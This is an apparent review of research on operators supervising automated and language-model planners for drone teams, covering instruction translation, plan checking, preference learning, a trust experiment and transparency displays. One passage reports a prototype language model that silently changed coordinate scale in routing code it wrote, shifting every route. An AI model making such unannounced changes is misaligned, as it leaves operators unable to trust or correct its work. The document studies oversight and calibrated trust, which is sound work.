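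Singh and colleagues tested only whether the operators' instructions contained useful information. They left out an important step in a working system, where the planner replans after an instruction and the operator checks the result before approving it. They also warn that plans can look unfamiliar when the operator states a general rule instead of giving each drone its moves. About three-quarters of the instructions were general rules, and unfamiliar plans might make operators trust the planner less.

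Planning was too slow for many real missions. It took less than a second on average without the new constraints and 55 seconds with them. In the headwind task, planning time depended heavily on how the instructions were worded. The planner needed 1.1 seconds when one participant assigned each drone a ship, but 185 seconds when another asked for drone 2 to photograph both ships. These instructions were preferences that the planner could violate for a penalty, so it couldn't use them to rule out plans in advance. A no-fly zone would have to be a strict rule, since the planner could violate a preference.

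People can also give a planner general advice that applies to a whole type of problem, unlike the instruction about fog, which is useful only until the fog lifts. Robohub's *Researchers add a splash of human intuition to planning algorithms* (2017) describes earlier work at MIT that encoded the strategies of good human planners and improved award-winning planning programs by 10 to 15%.

### Language models as translators

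Singh and colleagues took about 30 minutes to translate a set of six instructions by hand. Language models can now do this kind of translation in seconds, and engineers have connected them to drones. In a survey of such projects, *When Large Language Models Meet UAV Projects* (2025), planning for a single drone was still the most common use.

Many designs give the language model a narrow job and leave the calculations to other software. In *Next-Generation LLM for UAV* (2025), the model interprets the instruction, and separate programs work out the destinations, path and trajectory. The system succeeded in over 97% of medium- and long-range missions and translated the instruction in under three seconds. The success rate comes from flights between pairs of airports, so it doesn't measure how well the system divides work among several drones, though one demonstration was a patrol with more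 than one drone.

*LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation* (2026) automates the step that Singh and colleagues did by hand. A language model turns the instruction into a temporal-logic formula with time limits, and a planner computes a route that satisfies it. In an outdoor test, one rule kept the drone out of every no-fly zone throughout the 60-second mission. The drone finished its patrol in time and found the person it was looking for. The test involved only one drone and a few marked regions, so it provides little evidence about larger teams.

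Errors are much more common when the model has to coordinate a team. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MultiUAV-Plat*, tested language models on 1,500 plain-language tasks in simulated missions with 3 to 30 drones. The models could see only what was near a drone, and a task counted as passed only if the drones met every condition. Pass rates ranged from 31% to 70%. The best run combined the model DeepSeek V4 Pro with a procedure for observing, planning, acting and checking:

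| Type of task | Tasks passed in the best run |
| --- | --- |
| Basic operations | 98% |
| Delivery | 97% |
| Navigation | 75% |
| Search | 70% |
| Coordinating several drones | 54% |

In the best run, the drones met an average of 85% of a task's conditions but passed 70% of tasks, so many failed plans were mostly right. An operator could easily approve such a plan because it would look sensible apart from one error, such as a drone going to the wrong target or a place that no drone searched.

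These rates are hard to apply to real missions for two reasons. Real operators would probably use stronger models, and with a simple method, switching from Doubao 2 Pro to DeepSeek V4 Pro raised the pass rate from 31% to 64%. But the model could also try again after a failure because the test platform reported whether it had completed the task, feedback it would not get over a real forest.

*UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026) reports a far higher success rate. The operator writes one sentence, such as a request to check houses for a fire, without naming a location. A language model picks places to inspect on an older aerial map, and a fixed program divides them among up to five drones. The drones found the incident in 244 of 255 simulated missions (95.7%). This test was easier to pass because one reported image of the incident counted as success.

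An error in a prototype led to the fixed program. One language model wrote the routing code itself and changed the scale of the coordinates without notice, which shifted every route. In the finished system, the model does not handle such geometry. The system also discards suspicious answers, such as supposed buildings in a perfectly straight, evenly spaced line.

Of the 11 failures, 5 happened because the model chose no place near the incident. The system shows the chosen places on a map before the drones leave, so an operator with local knowledge could have added the missing house. In the other 6, a drone flew over the incident but the image-recognition model didn't report it, which an operator couldn't have foreseen from the map. The operator also has to check the images afterwards. A typical mission returned 37, and the typical share showing no incident ranged from 5% for oil spills to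 43% for wildfires. No people took part in the study, so nobody knows how many errors operators would catch.

### Checking a plan before the vehicles follow it

Software can do some of the checking. *PEACE* (2026) describes a single-drone system that checks each plan against safety constraints before sending it. If the plan fails during flight, the language model can revise it a limited number of times. In *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026), a supervising program passes the model's commands to a group of drones and applies rules such as a minimum distance between them. It can also stop a mission that turns out to be infeasible.

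These checks can't establish that the system interpreted the operator's instruction correctly. If the operator says "keep the drones out of the fog", the language model might translate this as a ban on taking photographs in the fog or a ban on flying through it. Software can prove that a plan obeys either rule, but only the operator knows which one they meant. Showing the formula would help few operators. A message such as "Drone 2 will cross the fog without taking photographs" would reveal a misunderstanding much faster.

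In *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) combine both kinds of checking. They express the mission's rules, such as rescuing casualties before fighting fires, in temporal logic and compute which task orders the rules allow. A language model then proposes steps for each task, the operator confirms or changes them, and an optimization program assigns them to robots. In simulated emergencies at a chemical plant, the system completed 96% of its tasks, compared with 76% for the best rival system.

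Removing human verification reduced the plans' quality, judged by their similarity to experts' plans, from 9.8 to 5.9 and the number of completed tasks from 97.6 to 57.4. It also reduced planning time from 15.2 to 2.5 seconds, so each check had added nearly 13 seconds. The checks seem worth the extra time here, although this measure of quality favours human corrections.

It is less clear how much work the checking involves. In one 11-minute simulation with 40 robots, a single operator made 140 inputs, or about one every five seconds. Chen, Zhu and colleagues describe the operator's involvement as sparse, but that rate would leave an OPS-USERS operator little time for anything else. In a separate study with 18 volunteers, the system reduced the average number of interventions from 3.49 with manual planning to 0.79, and the volunteers rated their workload lower. But manual planning is itself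 very demanding, so a lower workload than that may still be substantial.

### Learning preferences from past choices

A planner could also infer an operator's goals from the schedules they choose. In the example with X and Y, choosing X implies that coverage has more than 1.25 times the weight of tracking. If the operator later prefers Y to a schedule with 0.8 for coverage and 0.3 for tracking, that implies a ratio below 2. Together, the two choices narrow the ratio to between 1.25 and 2 without the operator having to state a number.

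This works only if the choices reflect what the operator wants. An operator in a hurry may pick X without noticing how little tracking it includes. The program then learns to give tracking too little weight, and its next proposals all favour coverage. If the operator accepts them out of habit, the program counts each acceptance as further evidence that the operator prefers coverage to tracking.

A program can allow for operator errors, but this only helps with occasional slips. Suppose it initially gives equal odds to the operator caring more about coverage or more about tracking, and assumes that people choose wrongly 10% of the time. One mistaken choice moves the odds to 9 to 1 in favour of the wrong priority, and one correct choice moves them back to even. If the operator makes the same mistake three times in a row out of habit, the odds reach 729 to 1, because the program treats the errors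 as independent.

A program can also learn the wrong weights from correct choices. An operator who ignores tracking for five minutes may be following orders, and the learned weights will be wrong as soon as those orders change. The weights also depend on whose choices the program learns from. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) points out that two experienced commanders may make different decisions in the same situation. Averaging their weights could produce plans that neither would choose.

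In *Data sparse inference of operator spatial reward models in uncertain environments*, Ray, Pandey and Ahmed (2026) argue that past missions are a poor guide in wilderness rescue because each one is different. In their example, rescuers look for an overdue backpacker whose car is parked at an unusual access point. Unexpected snow and wind may have led him to shelter behind something that blocks the west wind. Few earlier searches would have involved that combination.

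The RINAO system learns from what the operator enters for the current mission. The operator sketches areas on a map, marks places to visit or avoid, and adds phrases such as "Go north of the neighborhood". RINAO combines these with data on trails and tree cover to estimate how valuable each part of the map is to search. A separate planner adds this value to its own score, so different planning algorithms can use the operator's preferences. RINAO also includes an estimate of how accurate the operator's inputs are.

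Ten public-safety experts, with a median of 13.5 years of experience, tested RINAO on a search area of 39 square kilometres. Ray and colleagues compared it with inverse reinforcement learning, a standard way of inferring goals from examples of behaviour. RINAO matched the experts' priorities at least as well, with about a tenth of the data and computing time. The test measured agreement with the experts, so it can't show whether they were looking in the right places. RINAO displays its estimates on the map, so an operator who sees that the estimate for a sheltered valley is too low can correct it before the drone sets off.

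## What operators are told and shown: an experiment on trust

Operators rarely correct a plan unless they suspect something is wrong with it. Their suspicions may depend on what others have told them about the scheduler and on what the screen shows about its results. Clare tested both influences in an experiment with 48 operators and 96 missions. Clare, Cummings and Repenning (2015) later published part of the experiment in *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*.

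### What the experiment changed

The participants were students and researchers at MIT, aged 18 to 32, and only five had any military experience. Each worked through a tutorial, flew a 15-minute practice mission, passed a short test and then flew two 20-minute missions in OPS-USERS. The operator with the best results won a $100 gift card.

| What varied | Versions | Who got which |
| --- | --- | --- |
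| Comments about the scheduler, read after the tutorial | Positive, negative or none | 16 operators each |
| Reference curve on the plot of area searched | Low (ending at 53.2%) or high (ending at 76.6%) | 24 operators each |
| Feedback on the same plot | Current or 120 seconds late | Every operator flew one mission with each |

Psychologists call the use of such comments priming. The comments came from participants in the earlier experiment with adjustable goals. One had found the system "easy to use and intuitive to work with", while another thought the scheduler "makes some obviously poor decisions". The positive passage also included the statistic that 87% of earlier participants had found the scheduler fast enough, and the negative passage included the statistic that 53% had disagreed with its plans and wanted to assign tasks by hand.

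Clare was less honest about the reference curves, telling operators that the curve they saw showed the average area covered by earlier users. The low curve actually came from the 26 worst of the 60 earlier missions and the high curve from the 11 best. The true average was 61.7%. If final coverage was normally distributed, about 85% of the missions with the low curve ended above it, compared with about 5% of those with the high curve.

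Every two minutes, a small window prompted operators to rate, from 1 to 7, how well the system was performing, how well they expected it to be performing, and how much they trusted the scheduler.

### Comments from earlier users

| Average | Negative comments | No comments | Positive comments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust after the practice mission (1 to 7) | 5.13 | 5.44 | 6.19 |
| Trust during the missions (1 to 7) | 4.46 | 4.82 | 5.54 |
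| Trust questionnaire at the end (−28 to 44) | 9.3 | 14.1 | 15.3 |
| Area covered | 62.9% | 63.7% | 62.4% |

Positive comments raised trust compared with no comments, both before the missions (p = 0.010) and during them (p = 0.009). Negative comments didn't significantly lower trust compared with no comments (p = 0.420 before and 0.300 during). The Psychologist's *In search of the optimum level of trust between human and machine* (2015) reports that negative comments led to lower trust, but this is established only in comparison with positive comments.

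Clare suggests that people may come to trust automation more because of what someone else says about it, but trust it less only after working with it themselves. The experiment may also have been too small to detect the drop in trust caused by negative comments. With 16 people in each group, a difference must be about one standard deviation for a comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The negative comments lowered trust by about a third of a standard deviation.

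The final questionnaire showed no significant difference between the groups (p = 0.371), and Clare concludes that the effect of the comments wore off. The effect probably did shrink, since the gap between the positive and negative groups was about 1.3 standard deviations after the practice mission and 0.4 at the end. But the final questionnaire asked 12 questions instead of one, so the two gaps aren't strictly comparable. The gap of 0.4 could still reflect a real difference between the groups.

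The groups did not differ significantly in how much area their vehicles covered (p = 0.984), although Clare had predicted, from a computer simulation, that negative comments would increase it. They also did not differ significantly in targets found, tracking time or hostile targets correctly destroyed. The data are compatible with negative comments reducing coverage by up to about 4 percentage points relative to positive ones, or increasing it by up to about 5, so a large overall effect is unlikely.

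### Mistaken attacks

In 14 of the 96 missions, an operator destroyed a friendly target, or destroyed a hostile one when orders forbade it. Operators who had read the negative comments flew 11 of those missions. Clare's test across all the missions gives p = 0.001, but it treats each operator's two missions as independent, and someone who misunderstood an order could easily make the same mistake in both.

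The 11 missions must have involved at least six of the 16 operators in the negative group, and the other three missions at most three of the remaining 32. Even if the numbers were exactly six and three, the difference would be fairly unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.04 by Fisher's exact test). This is the only sign that the comments affected mission results across all 48 operators, and it suggests that the negative comments did harm.

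The reason is less clear. Clare thinks operators in the negative group most likely had less attention to spare, so they missed the order not to fire or mislabelled a target. In the fifth minute, they took an average of 19.8 seconds to answer a chat question, compared with 13.9 seconds for the group with no comments and 12.3 for the positive group. In the eleventh minute, however, the group with no comments was just as slow as the negative group (27.4 and 26.9 seconds) and still made few mistakes. Operators in all three groups were also busy for a similar share of the time. Clare also suggests frustration with the scheduler as a possible cause, but he had told everyone that following the orders would count towards the prize.

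### A curve that few operators could match

The high reference curve was supposed to convince operators that the team was falling short. They would then trust the scheduler less, intervene more and cover more area. Most of this didn't happen:

| Average | Low curve | High curve | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How well the system was performing (1 to 7) | 5.31 | 4.88 | 0.034 |
| How well they expected it to perform (1 to 7) | 5.73 | 5.36 | 0.032 |
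| Trust in the scheduler (1 to 7) | 5.08 | 4.81 | 0.395 |
| Confidence in their own performance (1 to 5) | 2.88 | 2.02 | < 0.001 |
| Area covered | 62.8% | 63.2% | 0.961 |

Operators with the high curve did as well as the others but were 30% less confident in their performance. In written answers, 79% of them described pressure or frustration, compared with 13% of those with the low curve. Nearly half of the low-curve group, but nobody in the high-curve group, wrote that the plot made them feel good about their performance.

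Their expectations moved in the opposite direction to what Clare intended. He attributes this to frustration, but the wording of the question may also have contributed, because "expect" can mean either "predict" or "demand". An operator who is far below the curve may demand more from the system while predicting that it will do badly. By chance, the low-curve group also included more people who frequently played video games, and they tended to give higher ratings for both expectations and performance. That imbalance could explain part of the difference in ratings, but it can't easily explain written complaints about the plot.

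Operators responded to the plot in different ways. One with the high curve kept changing plans to make the line rise, while another "gave up trying to use" the plot. One with the low curve admitted having "probably slacked off". Another saw that the search was ahead of the average and turned to tracking targets, which seems a sensible use of the information. The plot changed the behaviour of 58% of operators by their own account, but Clare found no significant difference between the two groups in how often they intervened.

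Late in the mission, the high-curve group reacted faster to messages. In the seventeenth minute, they answered a question in 12.1 seconds on average, compared with 18.7 for the low-curve group. They may have been trying harder. Clare also suggests that they may have turned to the chat box because the search was going badly.

Clare recommends trying a more achievable curve. The true average would be an obvious choice, since about half of operators would finish above it and it would match what they had been told.

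### Late feedback, or a different mission?

In the missions with the 120-second delay, operators used intelligence to correctly relabel 52.6% of the unknown targets they had found, compared with 71.4% when the plot was current (p = 0.002). This is strange because the plot showed only the area searched, which had nothing to do with identifying targets. Operators answered questions about the mission about as accurately with the delay (64.7%) as without it (64.0%), and they could still see on the map where the vehicles had recently searched. Clare found no difference in the operators' actions that would explain the lower relabelling accuracy.

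The explanation may lie in the two missions, which had targets in different places. Clare balanced the order in which operators experienced the delay, but doesn't say whether each mission appeared equally often with and without it. He also left the delay out of his analysis of reaction times because the missions had different messages. That choice would make most sense if the delay always came with the same mission. If so, the results can't separate the effect of the delay from that of the mission, and one mission's intelligence messages may have been easier to miss.

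Two other differences fit this explanation. Vehicles in the delayed missions covered 65.1% of the area, compared with 60.8% in the others, and tracked targets 85.8% of the time, compared with 90.0%. Clare reports neither difference as significant (p = 0.486 and 0.968). But his analysis adjusted for a questionnaire score that measured how well people reflect on their own learning. Unless he first subtracted the average score, his test estimated the effect of the delay on someone who scored zero, and the participants scored between 141 and 229.

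A simple comparison of each operator's two missions, using the published averages and standard deviations, gives p-values of about 0.015 for area and 0.003 for tracking. This assumes that each operator's results in the two missions were unrelated. If the same people tended to do well in both, the p-values would be lower. The two kinds of mission therefore probably differed, with more searching and less tracking in the delayed ones. A late plot probably didn't improve searching, but targets that are harder to find could leave vehicles with more time to search.

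### How trust changed during the missions

At the end, Clare asked operators whether their trust in the scheduler had risen or fallen over time:

| Answer | Share of the 48 operators |
| --- | --- |
| It fell | 42% |
| It rose | 17% |
| It both rose and fell | 21% |
| It didn't change | 17% |
| No answer | 4% |

The answers didn't differ between the groups with different comments or curves. The ratings during the missions also declined on average (p < 0.001).

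Many operators lost trust when the scheduler left out a task or sent a vehicle along a path they didn't expect. One gained trust after seeing how the assignments changed when priorities changed. Another wrote that "if there was a lot happening it was easier to just trust" the scheduler. Clare points out that this comment may describe reliance more than trust. A busy operator may accept a plan they doubt because they have no time to check it, so the number of accepted plans is a poor measure of trust.

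Operators also thought the system's performance declined during the mission, and their expectations fell more slowly. The gap between the two ratings grew to about 10% as trust fell. Clare takes this as support for the idea that people lose trust when automation falls short of their expectations, but acknowledges that the ratings alone can't prove it.

Operators may have lost some trust in the scheduler because they misread the plot of the vehicles' progress. The vehicles cover new ground quickly at first and then more slowly, because less of it remains. An operator who sees the line on the plot flatten could conclude that the scheduler is getting worse when it is working just as it did at the start. Comparing the vehicles' progress with what a good team would achieve by the same point in the mission would avoid this, provided that the comparison is realistic.

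### The finding about video-game players

Clare, Cummings and Repenning most prominently report that people who often play video games performed 10% better when comments had lowered their trust than when comments had raised it. Across all 48 operators, the comments made no detectable difference to the area covered. The paper's abstract omits this, but The Psychologist includes it and says the researchers found the gamer result on "picking apart their subject pool".

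That description is fair. None of Clare's five hypotheses mentioned gamers. He turned to them after seeing that frequent players spent less of the mission busy, and that the two curve groups contained different numbers of them. He counted anyone who played at least weekly as a gamer, which gave 18 people:

| | Negative comments | No comments | Positive comments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of gamers | 5 | 7 | 6 |
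| Gamers' mouse clicks per mission | 381 | 299 | 277 |
| Number of other operators | 11 | 9 | 10 |
| Other operators' mouse clicks per mission | 348 | 368 | 343 |

The 10% comes from comparing the five gamers who read negative comments with the six who read positive ones. The vehicles covered 66.0% of the area in the negative-comment group and 59.6% in the positive-comment group, a difference of 6.4 percentage points (p = 0.086). Neither group differed significantly from the gamers who read no comments, so the experiment doesn't show that negative comments led to better coverage than none.

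If all 22 missions were independent, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1 point in favour of positive comments to 14 points in favour of negative ones. But the missions came from only 11 people, so the real uncertainty is larger. Clare also reports p = 0.046 for gamers who had the low curve, but that comparison has four people on each side.

Because the two full groups covered almost the same area, the published figures imply that non-gamers covered less on average with negative comments (about 61.5%) than with positive ones (about 64.1%). That difference could easily be due to chance, but anyone acting on the gamer result should also consider that negative comments might slightly worsen other operators' performance.

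The evidence that gamers changed their behaviour is stronger. Gamers who read negative comments replanned more often than those who read positive ones (p = 0.015) and created more search tasks (p = 0.036), but were not significantly busier. Operators in the best of the earlier 60 missions had done the same. Comments also affected the number of mouse clicks differently for gamers and non-gamers (p = 0.019), although Clare added that measure after the experiment.

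Whether trust caused the change is less certain. One positive comment read, "I usually just accepted the plan created by the automated scheduler." A new operator could take this as advice on how to use the system. The gamers who read it may have intervened less because they were following an example, regardless of how much they trusted the scheduler. An experiment that varied only the praise, without mentioning what earlier users did, would separate the two explanations.

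Clare argues that gamers tend to trust automation too much. They began the missions with more trust than other operators (p = 0.024), but their trust later fell to about the same level. *Video Game Experience And Gender As Predictors Of Performance And Stress* reports a separate experiment with 101 people, in which gamers also trusted automation more when the work was demanding. But participants with more gaming expertise did better on a demanding surveillance task. In Clare's experiment, how often people played video games had almost no correlation with area covered (0.008) and a weak positive correlation with tracking time (0.211). If gamers did trust the scheduler too much, their other skills apparently made up for it.

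### How many comparisons, and which operators?

Clare's summary of the main results contains 65 significance tests: 24 for the comments, 24 for the curves and 17 for the delay. If nothing in the experiment had any effect, about three of them would still fall below p = 0.05. Twelve did, so at least some of the effects are clearly real. The effects on trust and confidence are the most convincing, because they had low p-values and Clare had planned to measure them.

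The gamer analysis added many more tests to those 65. Elsewhere in the thesis, Clare ran six regressions on operators' backgrounds and lowered the significance threshold to 0.008 to allow for the number of tests. The difference in area covered between the two groups of gamers isn't significant even at the usual threshold of 0.05. A new experiment would need about 30 gamers in each group, flying one mission each, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. Clare also calls for a larger sample.

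The operators were also beginners who were still learning, and they took 16% less time to review a schedule in their second mission than in their first. Strangers' comments probably matter most to people with little experience, and a professional with hundreds of hours on the system might ignore them. The five participants with military experience scored an average of 0.8 on the final trust questionnaire, compared with 14.3 for everyone else. Five people are too few to say much about military operators in general (p = 0.085 in a direct comparison), but making trained crews more sceptical could be the wrong goal if they already distrust the scheduler.

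### Why higher trust isn't always better

The idea of lowering trust came from the 60 missions with adjustable goals. After each mission, operators rated their satisfaction with the scheduler's plans from 1 to 5. Those who flew the 11 missions with the highest area coverage were less satisfied than those who flew the 26 with the lowest (p = 0.007). Across all the missions, coverage also tended to be lower when satisfaction was higher, but this trend was not quite significant (p = 0.064). Less satisfied operators created more search tasks (correlation −0.394).

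Clare had no trust ratings from those missions, so he used satisfaction ratings instead. He concluded that the best operators recognized the scheduler's weaknesses and made up for them. That is plausible, since the vehicles' short-sighted search leaves gaps. But operators rated their satisfaction after the mission, and someone who has spent 20 minutes filling gaps in a search has good reason to be dissatisfied, even if they started with complete trust.

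The trust experiment also gives a reason to doubt that satisfaction is a good measure of trust. Operators who read positive comments trusted the scheduler about a point more during the missions than those who read negative comments, but the two groups were about equally satisfied with its plans (2.69 and 2.63 out of 5).

This experiment measured trust throughout each mission, which allows a better comparison. Clare compared the 17 missions with the highest area coverage to the 15 with the lowest. Operators in the best missions had moderate trust throughout. Those in the worst missions started with more trust, which then fell until the two groups no longer differed significantly. The groups differed significantly in how their trust changed (p = 0.006) but not in their average trust (p = 0.304). Clare thinks the operators in the worst missions noticed the scheduler's limits too late. They may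 also have lost trust because they saw the search going badly.

Among the 30 non-gamers, the 15 who started with high trust and the four who started with low trust didn't differ significantly in area covered, search tasks or replanning. Four people are too few to rule out an effect, but the result doesn't support a general rule that less trust leads to more guidance and a better search.

Too little trust also has drawbacks. In *Modeling the Impact of Operator Trust*, Gao, Clare and colleagues analysed a simulated search and rescue mission in which operators could take manual control of the robots, and did so when they lost trust in the planner. Operators who rarely took control performed worst. Those who took control most often performed no better than those who did so moderately often, and they reported a higher workload.

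Knowing when to be suspicious may matter most. Suppose a scheduler makes 40 proposals during a 20-minute mission, and four of them leave out something important. An operator who accepts every proposal misses all four omissions, while one who checks each proposal for 15 seconds catches them but takes half the mission to do so. If the omissions occur only in the ten proposals that drop a high-priority task, an operator who knows this can check just those ten and catch all four omissions in two and a half minutes.

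That operator might reasonably give the scheduler a 6 on a scale from 1 to 7, because it is usually right. Another operator could also give it a 6 and never check anything. General praise or criticism of the scheduler can raise or lower the rating, but it doesn't help a new operator decide which proposals to check. A warning that the vehicles tend to neglect distant areas would be more useful.

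## Showing plan quality, uncertainty and reasons

A display can help an operator decide which proposals to check by showing a plan's score, how the plan compares with the alternatives, how uncertain the prediction is, and why the planner chose that plan.

Suppose the current schedule on the imaginary coast scores 200 points, including 40 for searching the harbour. The planner proposes dropping the harbour and searching two coves instead, worth 26 points each. The new score is 212, a 6% improvement, which would be enough to trigger a replan prompt in OPS-USERS even though the commander cares most about the harbour.

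| What the display shows | Example | What the operator can tell | What the operator can't tell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score | 212, up from 200 | The formula favours the new schedule | Whether the formula counts what matters to the commander |
| Comparison | Adds two coves, drops the harbour | What the team would gain and lose | Whether the team had to give up the harbour |
| Uncertainty | 71% chance that the new schedule really scores higher | How much weight to give the 12-point lead | Whether the formula leaves something out |
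| Reasons | The coves take as long as the harbour and are worth 52 points to its 40 | Which assumption to challenge | Whether the planner missed a better option |

An operator who sees only the score would probably accept the new schedule. The comparison reveals the problem at once if it names the tasks. The coloured shapes in the Schedule Comparison Tool don't name them, so they could just make the new schedule look fuller.

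The reasons also help the operator fix the problem. If the harbour were worth more than 52 points, the scheduler would keep the current schedule, so the operator can raise the harbour's priority. If the operator only rejected the proposal, the values would stay the same and the scheduler could propose the same swap again a minute later.

It is better to show the chance that one schedule will outscore the other than to show separate error bars, which don't indicate how much error the schedules share. Suppose each schedule's predicted score has a standard error of 15 points. If the two errors are independent, the new schedule's 12-point lead has a standard error of about 21 points, which gives it a 71% chance of scoring higher. But the two schedules share most of their tasks, so a headwind that slows the boat would lower both scores. If the shared errors cancel and leave a standard error of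 only 5 points in the lead, the chance rises to 99%, although the separate error bars would look the same. Neither percentage takes the commander's request into account.

### Accepting good plans and rejecting bad ones

Operators' trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the planner is in the current situation. Researchers usually test this by measuring the share of good plans that operators accept (correct acceptance) and the share of bad plans that they reject (correct rejection). An operator who accepts every plan scores 100% on correct acceptance and 0% on correct rejection. Making operators more trusting tends to raise correct acceptance and lower correct rejection, whereas a display that improves their judgement can raise one rate without lowering the other.

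*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested this with a software agent that recommended how to use several uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, the agent offered a preferred Plan A and a second choice, Plan B. Participants also received messages about patrols, the vehicles and the commander's wishes. In three of every eight missions, this information made Plan A the wrong choice, much as the commander's interest in the harbour does.

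Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. The first showed only the basic plan. The second added reasons, such as the vehicles' speed and sensor coverage, in a text box and a chart. The third also marked what was uncertain, for example how fog would affect a vehicle's speed.

Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact on Key Human-Autonomy Teaming Variables*, reviews the results. The table applies the reported rates to 800 missions, in 500 of which Plan A is right:

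| | Basic plan | With reasons | With reasons and uncertainty | Accepting every Plan A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good plans accepted, out of 500 | 380 (76%) | 435 (87%) | 445 (89%) | 500 (100%) |
| Bad plans rejected, out of 300 | 165 (55%) | 201 (67%) | 243 (81%) | 0 |
| Correct decisions, out of 800 | 545 | 636 | 688 | 500 |
| Total plans accepted | 515 | 534 | 502 | 800 |

With the basic display, participants did only slightly better than someone who accepted every recommendation. Showing the planner's reasons helped them both accept good plans and reject bad ones. Adding uncertainty mainly helped them reject bad plans, and the further 2-point rise in correct acceptance wasn't significant. The number of bad plans accepted fell from 135 to 57, but the total accepted barely changed. Counting how often operators agree with a planner would therefore have missed almost all of the improvement.

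Response times and workload did not differ between the displays. Participants trusted the agent's suggestions more with the fullest display than with the basic one, so trust and judgement improved together in this case.

The benefit might be smaller with a real planner. The reasons on the screen were always accurate, and the notes about uncertainty may have drawn attention to the factor that made Plan A wrong. A real planner can't flag a factor that is missing from its model.

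Mercado and colleagues' fullest display combined predictions with uncertainty, so the experiment couldn't separate their effects. *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) compared three displays in a similar base-defence task. The first showed reasons, the second added predicted results, and the third also added uncertainty. A typical note about uncertainty listed the length of a search as unknown and gave the agent's assumption that it would be quick, so the operator had a specific assumption to question.

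*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reports that the experiment's participants performed best with the fullest display, which did not increase their workload. But they took significantly longer to respond when the display showed more, unlike Mercado and colleagues' participants. All three displays included reasons, so the experiment can't show how much the reasons themselves helped.

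The effect on trust is less clear. The 2018 review reports that participants trusted the agent's ability to analyse information more when the display showed more. However, Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2017), in *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming*, warned that showing uncertainty could reduce trust and make a system seem less usable. A slight drop in trust may only mean that the operator better understands what information the planner lacks.

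### When more detail doesn't lead to better checking

In an experiment by Wright and others, which both reviews describe, an agent recommended route changes to people guiding a convoy of vehicles. People accepted fewer bad recommendations when the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog ahead. This benefit disappeared when the message also gave the age of the fog report. A report from an hour ago is hard to interpret because the fog may have cleared or thickened since. The people who saw only the reason made the best decisions but reported the lowest trust, so choosing a display by trust ratings would have led a designer to the wrong one.

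In a second version of the experiment, participants had information about both routes, and the agent's reasons had little overall effect. Reasons may matter less when operators can compare the alternatives themselves.

In a series of experiments, researchers in Western Australia have tested displays for choosing between two vehicles. Participants weigh travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle, allowing for conditions along the route, such as rain. A program recommends one vehicle, but sometimes misses a condition or miscalculates its effect. The fuller display shows which conditions the program counted and how they changed each vehicle's scores, so participants can find mistakes by comparing it with the map.

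In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use, but automation confidence information does not*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) gave 131 students 200 missions each, with recommendations that were right 75% of the time. Among the students who didn't see confidence labels, the fuller display raised correct acceptance from 85% to 91%. Correct rejection stayed almost the same, at 72% and 73%. Across all students, the fuller display also increased trust, reduced workload and sped up correct decisions by about one second.

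At these rates, students chose the right vehicle in about 82% of missions with the sparse display and 87% with the fuller one. In 20 practice missions without a recommendation, the same group had chosen correctly 84% of the time. The recommendation with the sparse display therefore saved about two seconds per correct decision but didn't make the choices more accurate, even though students had more practice by then.

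Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, combined six experiments with this task and found the same pattern. With fuller displays, people accepted good recommendations more often and were better overall at telling good ones from bad, but they did not reject bad ones more often. They were also more inclined to agree with the program. In an earlier experiment by Bhaskara and others with several uncrewed vehicles, cited in the 2024 paper, more detail made people worse at telling good advice from bad.

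Detail helped Mercado and colleagues' participants reject bad plans but didn't help these students, possibly because of how often the advice was wrong. Mercado and colleagues' agent was right in only 62.5% of missions, so participants had good reason to check. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, more detail helped people reject bad advice from a less reliable program, but not from a more reliable one. The kind of error also differed. Mercado and colleagues' participants had to notice that an accurate explanation ignored something they knew, while the students had to find a mistake in the explanation itself.

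A planner that is right 95% of the time may give operators little reason to study its explanations, so they could miss the few plans that need correcting.

### Confidence labels

The 2024 experiment also tested whether the program should state its confidence in each recommendation. About half of the students saw labels saying that it was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and training told them that these meant 90% and 60%. In every 100 missions, the labels divided as follows:

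| Label | Good recommendations | Bad recommendations | Correct acceptance | Correct rejection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highly confident | 45 | 5 | 91% | 64% |
| Somewhat confident | 30 | 20 | 87% | 74% |

Students who saw the confidence labels accepted more recommendations when confidence was high and rejected more when it was low. But the two effects offset each other, and these students were no better overall at telling good recommendations from bad ones than students without labels. The fuller display didn't make the labels more useful.

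The numbers are also a reason not to decide by the confidence label alone. Someone who accepted every high-confidence recommendation and rejected every low-confidence one would be right 65 times out of 100, while someone who accepted them all would be right 75 times, because even a recommendation with 60% confidence is more likely to be right than wrong. The 2024 paper also describes an earlier study of aircraft icing in which many pilots said they had always rejected low-confidence advice, so they lost the benefit when it was correct.

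A confidence label may be more useful for deciding what to check. If an operator has time to check only half of the 100 recommendations and finds every error in those, checking at random would catch 12 or 13 of the 25 bad ones, while checking those with low confidence would catch 20. The students had up to 25 seconds for each mission and took about 10 to 12 seconds over correct decisions, so they never had to choose which recommendations to check. OPS-USERS operators have less time to spare, so labels might help them more.

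### Choosing from a ranked list

A planner can offer several plans and let the operator choose, instead of explaining a single proposal. In *Extending QGroundControl for automated mission planning of UAVs*, Ramirez-Atencia and Camacho (2024) added this feature to QGroundControl, a free program for controlling drones. Their planner looks for plans with different trade-offs between goals such as finishing sooner and using less fuel. It could return too many plans for an operator to compare, so a second program ranks them and removes near-duplicates.

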